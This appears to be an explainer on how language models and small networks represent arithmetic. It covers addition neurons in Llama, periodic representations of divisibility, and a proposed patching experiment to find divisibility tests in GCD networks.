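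*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. One of these neurons multiplies two signals. On questions about clock times, one of these signals is active whenever the starting hour is a multiple of 5.

A divisibility test could use this information, but the study doesn't show Llama using it to test divisibility or find a common divisor. Feucht and colleagues looked for circles of every size up to 150 and could reliably recover only those for 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They found none for 3 or 7. To change the model's answers, they had to make the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete, and Feucht and colleagues don't assume that other models work the same way.

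Even if a model used these circles to find common divisors, they would not be enough to find the GCD of 160 and 120, which is 40. All six circle sizes divide 100, so 160 and 60 have the same position on every circle. Since 40 divides 160 but not 60, the circles alone can't show that 40 is a common divisor. The largest common divisor they could show is 20.

Charton's networks receive the digits directly, so in base 10 they hardly need circles to test for divisibility by 2 or 5. Remainders would be more useful for a prime that doesn't divide the base. In base 1000, a network can test for divisibility by 3 by adding the remainders of the two digits. The modular addition networks and Llama also add remainders. GCD networks might do the same, though this is a guess that researchers could test.

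### How to find the divisibility tests

The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Charton's code is public and his smallest networks did almost as well as the standard one. Base 100 has the same prime factors as base 10 but would be more convenient, because almost every answer up to 100 is a single digit.

The next step is to choose inputs that differ in only one relevant way. In base 100, 120 has the digits 1 and 20, and changing just the last digit can remove either the factor of 8 or the factor of 5:

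| Pair | Digits of the second integer | Shared power of 2 | Shared power of 5 | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (160, 120) | 1, 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| (160, 115) | 1, 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (160, 136) | 1, 36 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Researchers would run the network on (160, 120) and replace one component's output with its output on (160, 115). If the answer changes from 40 to 5, the component carries information about the power of 2. If they used (160, 136) instead, a change from 40 to 8 would identify a component that carries the power of 5. Early components would probably affect both factors because they carry the digit itself, so the interesting components are those that change only one.

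Disabling these components could then distinguish the two procedures. Suppose that one component seems to be needed for the answer 40. It could be a test for 40 alone, or a test for 8 that the network uses for many answers. The pair (56, 24), whose GCD is 8, separates these possibilities:

| Component disabled | Answer to (160, 120) | Answer to (56, 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 |
| A test for 40 alone | 20 | 8 |
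| A shared test for 8 | 20 | 4 |

For primes that a network learns late, researchers could compare copies saved before and after the jump. They could take a base 1000 network that has learned 3 and give it 12,351 and another multiple of 3. The digits 12 and 351 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 3. If the network adds remainders, replacing its internal signal for 12 with the one for 13 should make the total 1 and remove the factor of 3 from the answer. Then also replacing the signal for 351 with the one for 353, which leaves a remainder of 2, should bring the total to 3 and restore the factor.
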